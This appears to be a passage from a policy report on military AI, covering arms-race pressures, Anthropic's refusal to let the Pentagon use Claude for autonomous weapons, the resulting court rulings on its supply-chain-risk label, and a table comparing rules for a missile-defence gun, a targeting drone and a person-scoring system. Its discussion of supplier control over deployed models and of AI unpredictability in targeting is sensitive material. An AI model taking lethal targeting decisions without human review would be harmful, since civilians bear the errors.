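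According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, governments do not know how much AI weapons will matter, so they may overestimate them rather than risk spending too little and falling behind, and rivals respond in the same way. The researchers also warn that the need for realistic tests could tempt states to try new systems in actual conflicts. Sharing information about failures might reduce both pressures, but an army has an obvious reason to hide its weapons' failures from a rival, so such sharing is more likely between allies.

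### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objections

Companies can also restrict how armies use their models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, its chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

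The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's reasons from the court's opinion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

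Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product. This is a reasonable concern, since an army cannot plan an operation around software that might stop halfway through. It is also a version of the argument from exploitability, except that the unforeseen behaviour is caused by the supplier instead of the enemy.

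The courts have disagreed about whether this justified the Pentagon's response. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, according to Reuters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the government's measures "slim". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depended on what Anthropic did to Claude, regardless of its motives. The dissenting judge thought the law covered hostile and deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract term was neither. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the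 case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic gave AI's unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At a hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority treated the same unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them as calling the model "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability is a good reason for caution, it also applies to the OpenAI and xAI models that replaced Claude.

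The dispute also shows that one supplier can do little to restrict military AI. The Pentagon switched to other models within months, and Anthropic's terms never applied to the small recognition models in drones. A company can also change its terms whenever it likes, and voters have no say in them. But suppliers often know more than their customers about where a model fails, so a public rule could require them to disclose this without giving them a veto over military operations.

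### A gun, a drone and a score

The three positions lead to different results for three kinds of system. The first is a gun that protects a ship from missiles, such as the American Phalanx. It finds targets by radar and can fire by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. It follows fixed rules about speed and direction, and few civilian objects near a warship move like an incoming missile. Deception can still cause accidents. In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse a missile. A Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

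The truck-hunting drone resembles the Hornet, and the system that scores people resembles Lavender. For both, the table separates uses in which a person approves each target from uses in which the software decides, because the rules may differ.

| System | The ICRC's two bans and limits | Regulation | Existing law with voluntary norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun | Permitted against missiles, under supervision | Permitted after tests with decoys, with safeguards for aircraft and nearby ships | Permitted |
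| Truck-hunting drone, operator approves each target | Permitted, because the operator selects the target | Permitted after robustness tests | Permitted |
| Truck-hunting drone, software chooses | Banned if its effects are unpredictable, otherwise only against clearly military vehicles away from civilians | Permitted in a limited area for a limited time, with incident reports | Permitted if the commander takes all feasible precautions |
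| System that scores people, officer approves each target | Outside both bans | Permitted only with independent evidence and enough time for review | Permitted if the officer properly verifies each target |
| System that scores people, weapon attacks on the score | Banned | Probably banned, since no independent check remains | No specific ban, but very hard to use lawfully |

All three positions allow the gun, even though it has more autonomy than the other systems usually do. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would make the gun useless against a fast missile and would protect few civilians.

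If the army uses the drone on an empty road at the front, the ICRC's limits and a good regulation might both permit the same attack. In a town, an army that relied on existing law could still argue that it had done everything feasible, and outsiders would find this hard to dispute without the test results.

The scoring system is the hardest case for the ICRC's proposal because the proposed bans do not apply when an officer approves each name. Existing law requires verification but sets no minimum time for it and no standard for the evidence. Only specific rules for decision support would clearly prohibit a 20-second review based on the same phone records that produced the score.
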